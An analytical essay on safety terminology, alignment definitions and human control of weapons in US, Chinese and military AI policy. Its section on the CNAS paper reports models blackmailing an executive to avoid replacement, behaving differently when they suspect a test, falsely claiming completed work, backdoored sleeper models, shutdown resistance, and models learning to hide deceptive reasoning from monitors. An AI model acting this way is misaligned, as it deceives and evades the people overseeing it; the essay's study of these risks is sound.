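Safety engineers usually compare a system with a limit someone has set, rather than simply calling it "safe". Khlaaf and Myers West trace this practice to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a society or a person will put up with. A risk threshold is the level above which someone must act and below which people may accept the risk.

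For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, roughly the ordinary risk of daily life, and a design target of 10⁻⁸. In a country of 340 million people, the upper limit would allow 34,000 deaths a year and the design target three or four. (The passage that Khlaaf and Myers West quote gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million people, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million.) An engineer can measure which of these limits a reactor meets, but cannot determine by measurement which one a country should adopt. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ended with estimating the risk, and that experts also deciding what everyone else had to accept was a mark of an autocratic society.

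Starr also distinguished two ways of valuing harm. An individual usually considers it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, but a planner who adds up the days considers the two equal. Starr thought that autocratic governments and military organisations tended towards the planner's approach, while democracies mixed the two.

Once there is a threshold, engineers have to turn it into requirements for particular equipment. They can use safety integrity levels (SILs), which define how reliably a protective system must work when needed.

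| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1–10% | 10–100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1–1% | 100–1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 1,000–10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001–0.01% | 10,000–100,000 |

Suppose a chemical tank would burst once every ten years without protection, and a regulator will accept one burst every 20,000 years. An automatic shutdown system then has to reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000. It may fail in no more than one of every 2,000 emergencies (0.05 percent), which puts it in SIL 3. To establish this with 95 percent confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about 6,000 realistic trials without a failure, because a system that failed once in 2,000 times would get through 6,000 trials only about 5 percent of the time.

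A safety case is an argument, based on such evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. Regulators often use it to decide whether to approve the system. For the tank, the engineers would describe how it could burst, show how the shutdown system prevents each kind of accident, and attach the test results. A good case also includes "defeaters", reasons why the argument might be wrong. For example, two pressure sensors offer less protection than they seem to if both run off the same power supply.

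Red-teaming comes from military exercises. In cold war planning, the red team was the group of officers who played the Soviet side in a war game. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to find out whether its staff notice and how well they respond. AI developers usually use the term more narrowly, for tests in which people try to make a model produce harmful output, such as instructions for a bomb, so that the developers can improve its safeguards. These tests may reveal a great deal about the model, but they cannot show whether an army's own analysts would notice if an enemy were manipulating the model they rely on.

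### Whether AI developers hollowed out the vocabulary

Khlaaf and Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI developers have borrowed the vocabulary of safety, removed its meaning and offered it back to the defence establishment, a practice they call "safety revisionism". They say that because no legislature or international body has decided how much risk people should accept from AI, companies and AI safety organisations have set the limits themselves, while using a supposed race with China and speculative fears of extinction to justify rapid adoption.

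In their view, these groups then changed what safety means. An engineer asks how a particular system could harm people or its surroundings, even when it works as intended. AI developers instead ask whether a model is aligned, or what it could do in general. A targeting program could follow its operators' instructions perfectly and still endanger civilians because it relies on bad data, so an alignment test would miss the hazard.

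Khlaaf and Myers West rely mainly on two company policies. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes a "robustness target" based on a safety case. Engineers instead set a threshold first, by risk analysis, and then use the safety case to show that the system meets it. A company that sets the target within the case could choose one that its product already meets. Anthropic's policy describes an "affirmative case" that a model will not try on its own to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West object that this claim has no numerical threshold and leaves terms such as "catastrophe" undefined.

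Khlaaf and Myers West fear that terms such as "safety case" could mislead the officials responsible for risk in defence projects, who may assume that a system meets a familiar military standard. Their example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up in August 2023 to study generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The task force was supposed to create a way to evaluate these models for defence. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, it looked at general capabilities instead of applying established safety methods. When it ended in December 2024, the Pentagon created an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell for "rapid user-centric experimentation" and released few details of how the cell would test systems.

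Aviation regulators approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and nobody issues a general certificate for "vehicles". Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that a high score on puzzles cannot establish that a model is fit to gather intelligence or select targets.

### How well the argument holds up

Several of these terms originated in the military or had long been used there. Red-teaming had already changed its meaning once, when it moved from war games to computer security, and the British Ministry of Defence required safety cases long before AI companies wrote about them. Defence officials therefore had their own definitions. The Pentagon also had its own system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882, which Khlaaf and Myers West cite. The task force was free to use that standard, whatever words companies chose.

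At least one senior official was not misled. Khlaaf and Myers West quote Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use. Khlaaf and Myers West name nobody who approved a system after misunderstanding a term. Task Force Lima is good evidence that the Pentagon preferred capability tests to older methods, but weak evidence that the developers' vocabulary caused this preference, because officials who wanted AI quickly had a motive to skip slow tests anyway.

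Khlaaf and Myers West draw a similarly weak inference from Vance's speech. They point out that the reliable power plants he praised depend on the discipline he dismissed as hand-wringing, and they blame talk of alignment for separating the word "safety" from that discipline. Vance's position is ironic, but he was mostly attacking regulation and alleged censorship, and companies would have complained about regulation whatever AI researchers meant by safety.

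Khlaaf and Myers West's account of democratic thresholds is also too simple. In a well-known 1969 article, Starr estimated the risk society would accept from the death rates people already tolerated when they drove, flew or hunted, without asking anyone to vote. For weapons, officials inside the defence ministry usually decide which remaining risks to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West make a stronger argument when they object that a company should not decide how much risk its own product may impose on others.

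A more technical objection is that nobody can yet state the hazards of general-purpose models as failure rates. Engineers can do this for the shutdown system on a chemical tank because they know what it has to do and can count how often it fails. But a general-purpose model may receive almost any request, and attackers look for the unusual ones that testers overlooked. Six thousand successful trials prove little if the next request is unlike any of them. Developers also replace their models every few months, so performance records soon go out of date. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no failures to count, so a company would have no data to support a claim of Safety Integrity Level (SIL) 3 protection against helping somebody build a biological weapon.

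Capability tests are a reasonable substitute here. If a model cannot help with a dangerous task even when experts try hard to make it, it is unlikely to cause harm that way for now. Researchers at the British institute and elsewhere have tried to build safety cases on this idea. In 2024 some of them published a safety case template for cyberattack risks. It lists the ways a model could help an attacker, identifies the skills each way requires, and links each skill to a test. The case fails if the list omits a way, if the model deliberately performs badly on the tests, or if somebody later gives it better tools. The template makes these weaknesses visible, as a list of defeaters does in an ordinary safety case.

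In 2025, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York, specialists in conventional safety engineering, proposed a method for making safety cases for AI systems, including frontier models. It links evidence about the model to the setting where people use it. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that such work makes general safety arguments easier to verify, but object that it still sets no concrete thresholds. They are right about the thresholds, but such work also means that the borrowed term can regain its original content, so their claim that it has been hollowed out is too sweeping.

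The history of nuclear power partly supports both sides. American regulators did not publish numerical safety goals until the 1980s, decades after the first commercial reactors started up, so a new technology can operate before anyone can calculate its risks well. But in the meantime, regulators added safety margins because they lacked reliable failure rates. They required strong containment buildings and backup systems, and made designers plan for specified severe accidents. By the same reasoning, an army that cannot estimate how often a model will fail should limit what it lets the model do.

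Before the incidents of 2026, Khlaaf and Myers West dismissed as speculative the idea that a model might act against its operators. AI companies have since disclosed that their agents broke into real organisations, and three American agencies have defined such behaviour precisely enough that instances can be counted. Safety engineers should now consider harm from a model's own choices among the hazards they assess. The incidents do not establish that AI could cause human extinction, but they make it harder to treat all alignment research as a distraction from real engineering.

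The case for older methods is strongest when a military uses a model for a specific job. An intelligence service that uses AI to transcribe intercepted Arabic calls can have fluent speakers check a sample from each dialect and count the mistakes. It can then decide how many are acceptable before anyone uses a transcript to choose a target. A test also has to cover the whole process. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote a paper on evaluating AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only whether an agent had booked the right flight, so they could miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

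Khlaaf and Myers West cite a press investigation into an Israeli program that estimated how many civilians a strike in Gaza might affect by counting mobile phones near the target. The program did not account for phones that were off or out of power, or for children without phones. No benchmark of general ability would reveal that error, but analysts doing an ordinary hazard analysis would start by checking whom the count leaves out.

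## What governments and militaries mean by alignment

In AI research, a system is aligned if it pursues the goals its designers or users intend, whether or not those goals are good. Governments have mostly focused on whose goals and values a system should serve. They test whether its answers match those goals and values, but a system can pass every such test and still have learned the wrong goal.

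### How a system learns the wrong goal

Developers cannot spell out everything they want from a complex AI system, so they train it on a set of examples to score well on a proxy, something they can measure in place of the intended goal. The proxy may reward behaviour that does nothing for the intended goal. Even if the proxy matches that goal, the system may learn a different one that happens to earn the same score in every training example.

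*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives an example of what researchers call reward hacking and one of what they call goal misgeneralisation. In the first, researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, with people judging its attempts through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. In the second, an agent had to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. It learned to go right, and when the researchers moved the coin, it ignored the coin and still went to the right-hand edge.

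Ordinary tests can miss both. If the coin is on the right in every test level, an agent that pursues the coin and an agent that just goes right will score the same, however many levels the testers run. If one level in a hundred has the coin elsewhere, a random sample of 100 levels has a 37 percent chance of including no such level. Making the agent more capable does not help, because a faster agent with the wrong goal only reaches the wrong place sooner. As Bostrom warned, good behaviour in a test may also be a pretence.

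### Three questions in one word

People who ask whether a system is aligned may be asking whether it does what somebody intended, whose intention should count, or which requests it should refuse. Suppose an army trains a model to schedule supply convoys with fewer reported delays. If the model learns to leave late convoys out of the reports, it is not doing what the army intended. The second question is whether the developer, the general or parliament should decide how much danger the drivers face. The third is whether the model should refuse to route a convoy through a demilitarised zone, even if a commander orders it to.

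Experiments can partly answer the first question. The other two are political and legal, and an elected government has a better claim to answer them than a software company does. Problems arise when officials decide whose values count and then treat agreement with those values as evidence that the system works as intended.

The Pentagon's AI office defines alignment in its glossary, as quoted by CNAS, as a measure of whether models "represent human preferences or values in their behaviors and outputs". A low score could mean that the model is faulty, or that it faithfully represents the wrong people. The term was already ambiguous among researchers, some of whom, CNAS notes, use it broadly enough to include the ethics of a system's effects on society.

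### The American order against "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order on the large language models (LLMs) that federal agencies buy. LLMs are the text-generating models behind chatbots. Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to accuracy and admits uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
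- **Ideological neutrality.** A model does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may still build in ideological judgments if the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

Trump justified the order by citing an AI model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders when users asked for pictures of them. He blamed training that put DEI above accuracy. Google, whose Gemini model drew such pictures in 2024, said it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had not accounted for cases where a range was clearly wrong. This was misalignment in the research sense, because the model did something Google had not intended. But Trump treated it as a question of whose values belong in a model, even though a developer with the opposite politics could make the same technical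 mistake.

The White House budget director, Russell Vought, turned the principles into purchasing rules that December. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), he told agencies that before using free, open-source models they should check "the alignment of such models" with the two principles, using alignment to mean conformity with a policy. He also dropped the words "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle, which made it sound more even-handed than it does in the order.

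Agencies must ask every seller for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. For riskier uses they can ask for more, including how the developer trained the model, the model's standing instructions, and whether the developer changed anything to satisfy a foreign government. They can also request the results of the seller's own bias tests, which might use pairs of prompts on political topics. For example, a tester might ask for a speech in favour of a tax cut and then one against it, and compare the responses for length, warmth and refusals.

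Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. More fundamentally, paired prompts measure only what a model says about politics, so they would not catch a coding assistant that alters its tests to make broken software look finished, although that is also a failure of truthfulness. The details about training could help an evaluator find such faults, but Vought told agencies to limit extra requests to matters directly relevant to the two principles.

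### Core socialist values

China's government regulates the AI services that companies offer to the public, not just the models it buys itself. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI, which took effect that August. Providers must uphold the "core socialist values", twelve values, including patriotism and the rule of law, that the Communist Party adopted in 2012. They must also prevent discrimination, false information, and content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms national unity. Providers of services that could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

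In February 2024, a technical committee set out how to test compliance. Its standard lists 31 risks, of which eight concern violations of core socialist values and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy and accuracy.

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 98% acceptable |
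| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row prevents a provider from passing by having its model refuse every question that sounds political. The test questions must cover topics such as China's political system, history and heroes, so a model must be able to discuss them acceptably. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that officials were also questioning companies' models directly.

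These tests are much more precise about refusal than the American rules, but testing a model's answers can establish little about its goals. A provider can meet the refusal target with a filter that blocks forbidden words before a question reaches the model, and the standard requires a list of at least 10,000 keywords. Passing therefore shows only that the state can accept the service's output. Chinese officials are aware of the risk that AI could slip out of human control, which the same committee discussed in a governance framework published in September 2024, but the licensing tests do not check for this risk.

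### DARPA's attempts to measure agreement

DARPA has tried to measure whether a machine decides as a particular person would. Its In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, deals with choices on which experts disagree, so there is no agreed set of right answers to score a machine against. The main example is battlefield triage, in which a medic short of help and supplies must choose whom to treat first.

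Researchers give medics scenarios and use the medics' choices to estimate attributes such as willingness to take risks. They then build a program that can decide according to a particular medic's profile, and calculate how closely its choices match that medic's. DARPA's ultimate test is whether people would delegate decisions to the program, so the evaluators show people decisions without revealing whether a human or a machine made them.

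In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Brian Hu and colleagues tried part of this with several open language models. They wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness and "moral desert", the idea that some patients deserve help more than others. If two people have equal injuries and one of them caused the accident, a decision-maker who considers moral desert treats the other person first. Written instructions alone could shift the models' choices towards different profiles, and combining several answers to the same question improved the match.

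So one model can decide according to very different values, which is useful for imitating a chosen medic. But somebody has to choose the medic, and matching that medic's choices in 62 written scenarios cannot show how the program would choose in the many battlefield situations unlike any of them.

A newer DARPA programme, ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), is meant to produce benchmarks for the ethics of autonomous weapons and other autonomous military systems. Its contractors generate many variations of a simulated mission, from ethically easy to hard, and try to measure how difficult each one is and how ready a system is to handle it. A drone might first encounter a lone tank in a desert, then the same tank beside a school. DARPA used the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI as its guide, so the programme measures agreement with the Pentagon's stated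 values. If the Pentagon changes those values, a system's score could change even if nobody has altered the system.

### The memo of 9 January 2026

In a six-page AI strategy memo issued by the Department of War (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and launched seven projects, each of which had to demonstrate something to its users within six months. One, GenAI.mil, offers commercial chatbots to three million military and civilian staff. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

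Hegseth made his claim that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" under the heading "Speed Wins", and he did not define alignment. He was accepting systems that pursue something other than what their operators want if he meant the research sense, or models that do not fully represent somebody's values if he meant the AI office's definition. Either way, he ranked the two risks the same way for every use. That ranking is plausible for a chatbot that summarises meetings, where a person can correct the mistakes, but far less plausible for an agent that helps select targets.

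He also told the AI office to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". He listed testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" had to be removed. A new board could waive any requirement not in statute.

A later section of the memo is titled "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" and subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it, Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that keeps them from answering truthfully, and gave the AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. He also ordered contract language requiring models to be free of company usage policies that limit lawful military uses. This order led to a dispute with Anthropic.

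Hegseth was therefore strict about whose values a model reflects and what it may refuse, but lenient about whether it works as intended. In his view, the department "must not employ" a model with the wrong ideological tuning, but should tolerate the risk that a model does not quite do what its operators intend.

"Responsible AI" already had a meaning at the Pentagon. In February 2020, during Trump's first term, Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for AI. An advisory board chaired by Eric Schmidt had drafted them.

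| Principle | What Esper's department promised in 2020 | The nearest thing in Hegseth's memo |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgment and care, and remain responsible for AI | One accountable leader for each project |
| Equitable | Deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | A ban on ideological tuning, and objectivity benchmarks |
| Traceable | Staff understand the technology and can audit its data and methods | Shared data catalogues and open interfaces, mainly to speed up integration |
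| Reliable | Testing within defined uses, throughout a system's life | Quick updates, with feedback from users in the field |
| Governable | Ability to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves | None |

The last of the five comes closest to the research meaning of alignment, because it assumes that a system may do something nobody intended. None of them was especially utopian. According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy officer, the Pentagon grounded them in the law of war, the Constitution and the statutes that govern the armed forces. Faster adoption was already an aim of the 2022 plan, which presented responsible AI as a way to achieve it by building trust in the technology.

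Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) observed that the memo omits ethical use. Hegseth did not repeal the principles, but he told the AI office to bring existing policies into line with his directives. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reports in neutral language that the memo "clarified" responsible AI as using models free from restrictive usage policies. "Responsible AI" now has a nearly unrelated meaning, which makes this one of the plainest cases of redefinition in American AI policy.

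### What has happened since

The Pentagon has struggled to deploy software quickly. Courtney reports that authorising software for military networks routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services he studied, and that the Army needs a separate authorisation for each setting in which it uses a system. On 12 January Hegseth announced that Pentagon networks would carry Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT did not join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil until 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The 30-day rule covers updates as well as first deployments, so this delay does not prove that the department has missed every deadline. It does suggest that a memo ordering faster deployment does not remove the work of connecting a model to a secure network.

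Hegseth's staff still wanted to test AI models. In March the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a system that could assess new models on military tasks as they came out. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes requirements to simulate failing networks, launch automated attacks on the models, and measure whether people working with AI do better than people or AI alone. The benchmarks also have to resist gaming, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. Such a system could detect many unreliable models and some that an enemy has hijacked, but it may miss a model that has learned the wrong goal if its designers don't test for that.

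Objectivity is harder to test. A critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asked what objectivity would mean for a model that assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targets. Testers can check a model's figure for a missile's range against a reference book, but they cannot check in advance its prediction of whether a neighbouring state will invade. The truthful answer to that question would often be "I do not know".

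On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates for the two principles in Trump's order. Vought had exempted national security systems, such as those for intelligence and weapons, but encouraged agencies to apply the rules to them too. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that John Tenaglia, the official in charge of contracting policy, called compliance mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the wording to the risk. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an AI answer seems to break the principles. If the contractor refuses to fix a confirmed violation, the department has grounds to act under the contract.

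The older version of responsible AI has fared worse. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), citing auditors' findings, reported that the division responsible for it had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan by April. Hegseth's memo cannot be the only cause, because a council that coordinates the work had stopped meeting in late 2024, before he took office. The council resumed in August 2025. The AI office moved down the hierarchy that same month, but one of its officials, Andrew Mapes, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had made AI more prominent and freed his office to work faster.

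The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some at an early stage. Most had taken at least the first steps towards following the older guidelines. But four said their project's requirements did not match those guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Monitoring is one of the few ways to notice that a system has learned the wrong goal, because the problem may appear only in use.

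### The commander's tool and the reply to it

There is a serious case for Hegseth's position on refusals. A commander who gives a lawful order needs equipment that responds the same way every time. If a model refuses halfway through an operation because the company that made it disapproves of the task, soldiers may die. Voters also did not choose the people who wrote the company's rules. The law already limits what commanders may do, and military courts can punish those who break it.

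CNAS concedes that developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, whereas armed forces have to keep secrets, deceive enemies and use force. A model might report its operators to outsiders if it wrongly concluded that they were doing something improper. For a commander, a developer's values can therefore also be a source of misalignment. The law firm Holland & Knight expects tension between the Pentagon's demands and the usual commercial safeguards, and suggests in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* that some companies may need separate products for military customers.

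But a tool that never refuses can still be unpredictable. CNAS argues that misalignment is a military risk distinct from ordinary unreliability. Its example is a targeting system that has learned to pick out the wrong things. Better sensors and a more capable model would make it better at finding the wrong targets. A wrongly learned goal is most likely to show in unfamiliar situations, which war produces partly because the enemy tries to create them.

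The evidence CNAS cites comes mostly from AI companies testing their own models:

- In a simulated office, leading models that faced replacement regularly blackmailed an executive whose affair they had discovered in his email. The researchers at Anthropic who ran the experiment acknowledged that the situation was contrived.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test in over 80 percent of cases on some alignment evaluations, against less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with that suspicion, it misbehaved more.
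- GPT-5 sometimes invented facts and citations, or claimed to have done things it had not, while its written reasoning showed that it knew better. These tests used conversations that resembled real ones.
- Anthropic deliberately trained models to behave normally until they met a trigger and then do harm. They passed standard safety tests, and further safety training did not remove the fault.

None of these experiments took place in a military system, and CNAS says that researchers have hardly studied whether a military setting makes models more or less likely to misbehave. Its sponsor, Coefficient Giving, is the renamed Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on AI risk. Still, the findings concern models from the same companies that supply the Pentagon. Grok 4, an earlier version of the chatbot now on GenAI.mil, showed a marked tendency to ignore instructions and resist shutdown. Since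 the paper appeared, AI companies have also disclosed break-ins at real organisations.

CNAS traces part of the problem to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. This method has driven much of the recent progress in AI, but it also rewards any shortcut that earns a high score. Punishing a model whenever its written reasoning mentions deceiving someone can make the problem worse, because the model may learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning and deceive people anyway. An agency that rejected every model with suspicious reasoning would push developers to train models this way. The contract templates of October 2026 penalise a model's answers rather than its reasoning, so the danger is smaller, but a contractor with 15 days to respond will be tempted to suppress the offending answer without finding its cause.

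CNAS called the urgency of Hegseth's strategy appropriate and did not ask the Pentagon to slow down. It recommended that agencies hire people who know alignment research and build test environments that realistically imitate military systems. It also proposed exercises that assume the model is working against its operators. A team would get the access such a model would have, such as to email and code, and try to cause harm without setting off the safeguards. Agencies could run these exercises without first deciding whose values the model should hold.

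It also recommended that agencies with sensitive uses consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that one company's model could check another's. GenAI.mil now offers models from three companies, though Hegseth's reasons for including them were speed and competition. How much safety this adds depends on how independent the models are. If all three companies reward their models in similar ways, the models may have learned similar shortcuts, and a model checking another could miss the faults they share.

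## What states accepted of the demand for human control of weapons

Since 2013, campaigners and many AI researchers have asked governments to keep people in control of each use of force. Nearly every government agrees that people should be involved, but governments disagree about how much a person has to know and decide for that involvement to count as control. The wording they have accepted mostly leaves this to commanders.

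### What a person in the loop can do

Officials and engineers often describe a weapon by a person's place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. The Phalanx, for example, is a gun on American warships that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles. With a human in the loop, such a gun fires only after an officer approves the shot. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself while an officer watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it fires whether or not anyone is watching.

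Even an officer in the loop may contribute very little. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it and to overlook whatever the machine fails to report. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with the help of a computer that was usually right. When the computer missed something that the gauges showed, students who had its help responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the computer recommended a wrong action, the students using it took that action about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

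The laboratory evidence comes from students, not trained officers, and a later experiment gave a more complicated result. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew the least about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among people who knew more. Good training therefore probably helps, but a short course might only turn distrust into overconfidence.

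An officer also needs time and some source of information besides the machine. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide what to do, and the equipment that would have connected them to the wider air-defence network was still on its way from the United States. They fired and killed both airmen. There was a human in the loop, but the crew had almost no way to discover the mistake.

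### From "meaningful" to "appropriate"

Article 36, a small British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013. British ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control, and the group wanted them to explain what that meant for individual attacks. In October more than 270 scientists and engineers called for a ban on weapons that use force without a person deciding to, and in 2015 AI researchers used the phrase in an open letter with many more signatories.

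Richard Moyes of Article 36 later set out what such control requires. The technology must be predictable, and its user needs accurate information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings. Someone must be able to judge the situation and intervene in time, and someone must be accountable for the result. In the Patriot case, a person approved the shot, but the crew lacked accurate information.

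The American wording is older than Article 36's phrase, so the Pentagon did not water that phrase down, though American diplomats later declined to adopt it. Ash Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The directive required that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" sets no minimum, and a commander can exercise "judgment" before launch without controlling the weapon afterwards. The vagueness was deliberate. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 American statement that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's surroundings.

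The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets stricter requirements than that phrase suggests. Weapons must pass realistic tests and finish an attack within the time and area their operators intended. If they can't finish within those limits, they must stop or request instructions. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected, which can include a "specific target group" such as a particular formation of tanks.

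Just Security describes a case that is hard to classify as autonomous or semi-autonomous. A brigade sends a drone swarm after a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected. The classification matters because senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and before use in the field, but need not review a semi-autonomous one. They also need not review supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons, and the deputy secretary can waive a review for urgent military need.

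The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks notes. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the reviews are because the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through them, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a legislative provision that would at least require the defence secretary to report waivers.

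The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June 2026, ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published revision. The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A person could meet that definition by supervising a system that acts on its own, or even by correcting it after an attack. A U.S. Senate (2026) bill, also from June, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, so that a later defence secretary could not simply delete the phrase.

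In April the Pentagon had already revised its principles for choosing targets, without announcing it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter anticipates a shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of war may require complete autonomy. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official, asked about the revision, said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may describe current practice accurately, but the new chapter anticipates less human control.

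### China's definition and the American declaration

In a paper for the UN talks in April 2018, China defined lethal autonomous weapons by five traits: they are lethal; no human intervenes in or controls any part of the task; nobody can stop them once they have started; they kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets; and they learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expect. In 2022 China called weapons with these traits "unacceptable". It said weapons were acceptable if people control them and can suspend them at any time.

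A weapon must have all of these traits to meet China's definition. An ordinary landmine comes close, because it kills without a human decision, takes no account of who steps on it and usually cannot be switched off, but it is excluded because it does not learn. No military would want a weapon that nobody could stop and that attacked its own side as readily as the enemy, so China could support a ban on using such weapons without giving up anything useful. The definition includes the researchers' worry about systems that exceed human expectations, but applies it only to a kind of machine that nobody is known to have built.

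The United States presented its own political declaration on military AI in February 2023. The first version asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and for human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons. The United States dropped both requests from the revised text it published that November, which asks personnel to exercise "appropriate care". Dozens of states have endorsed the revised text, which is not legally binding. It does ask governments to train people to guard against automation bias, and it covers decision-support software, which most rules on autonomous weapons leave out.

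### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the member states met informally for three years, then set up an expert group in 2016. In 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles, including one that "human responsibility" for decisions to use weapons must remain because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. But a commander can be responsible for an attack he barely understood, so the principle preserved only one of Moyes's conditions.

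The members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. At the 2021 review conference, they reaffirmed the principles and sent the subject back to the experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that the United States wanted a non-binding text clarifying what international law already requires.

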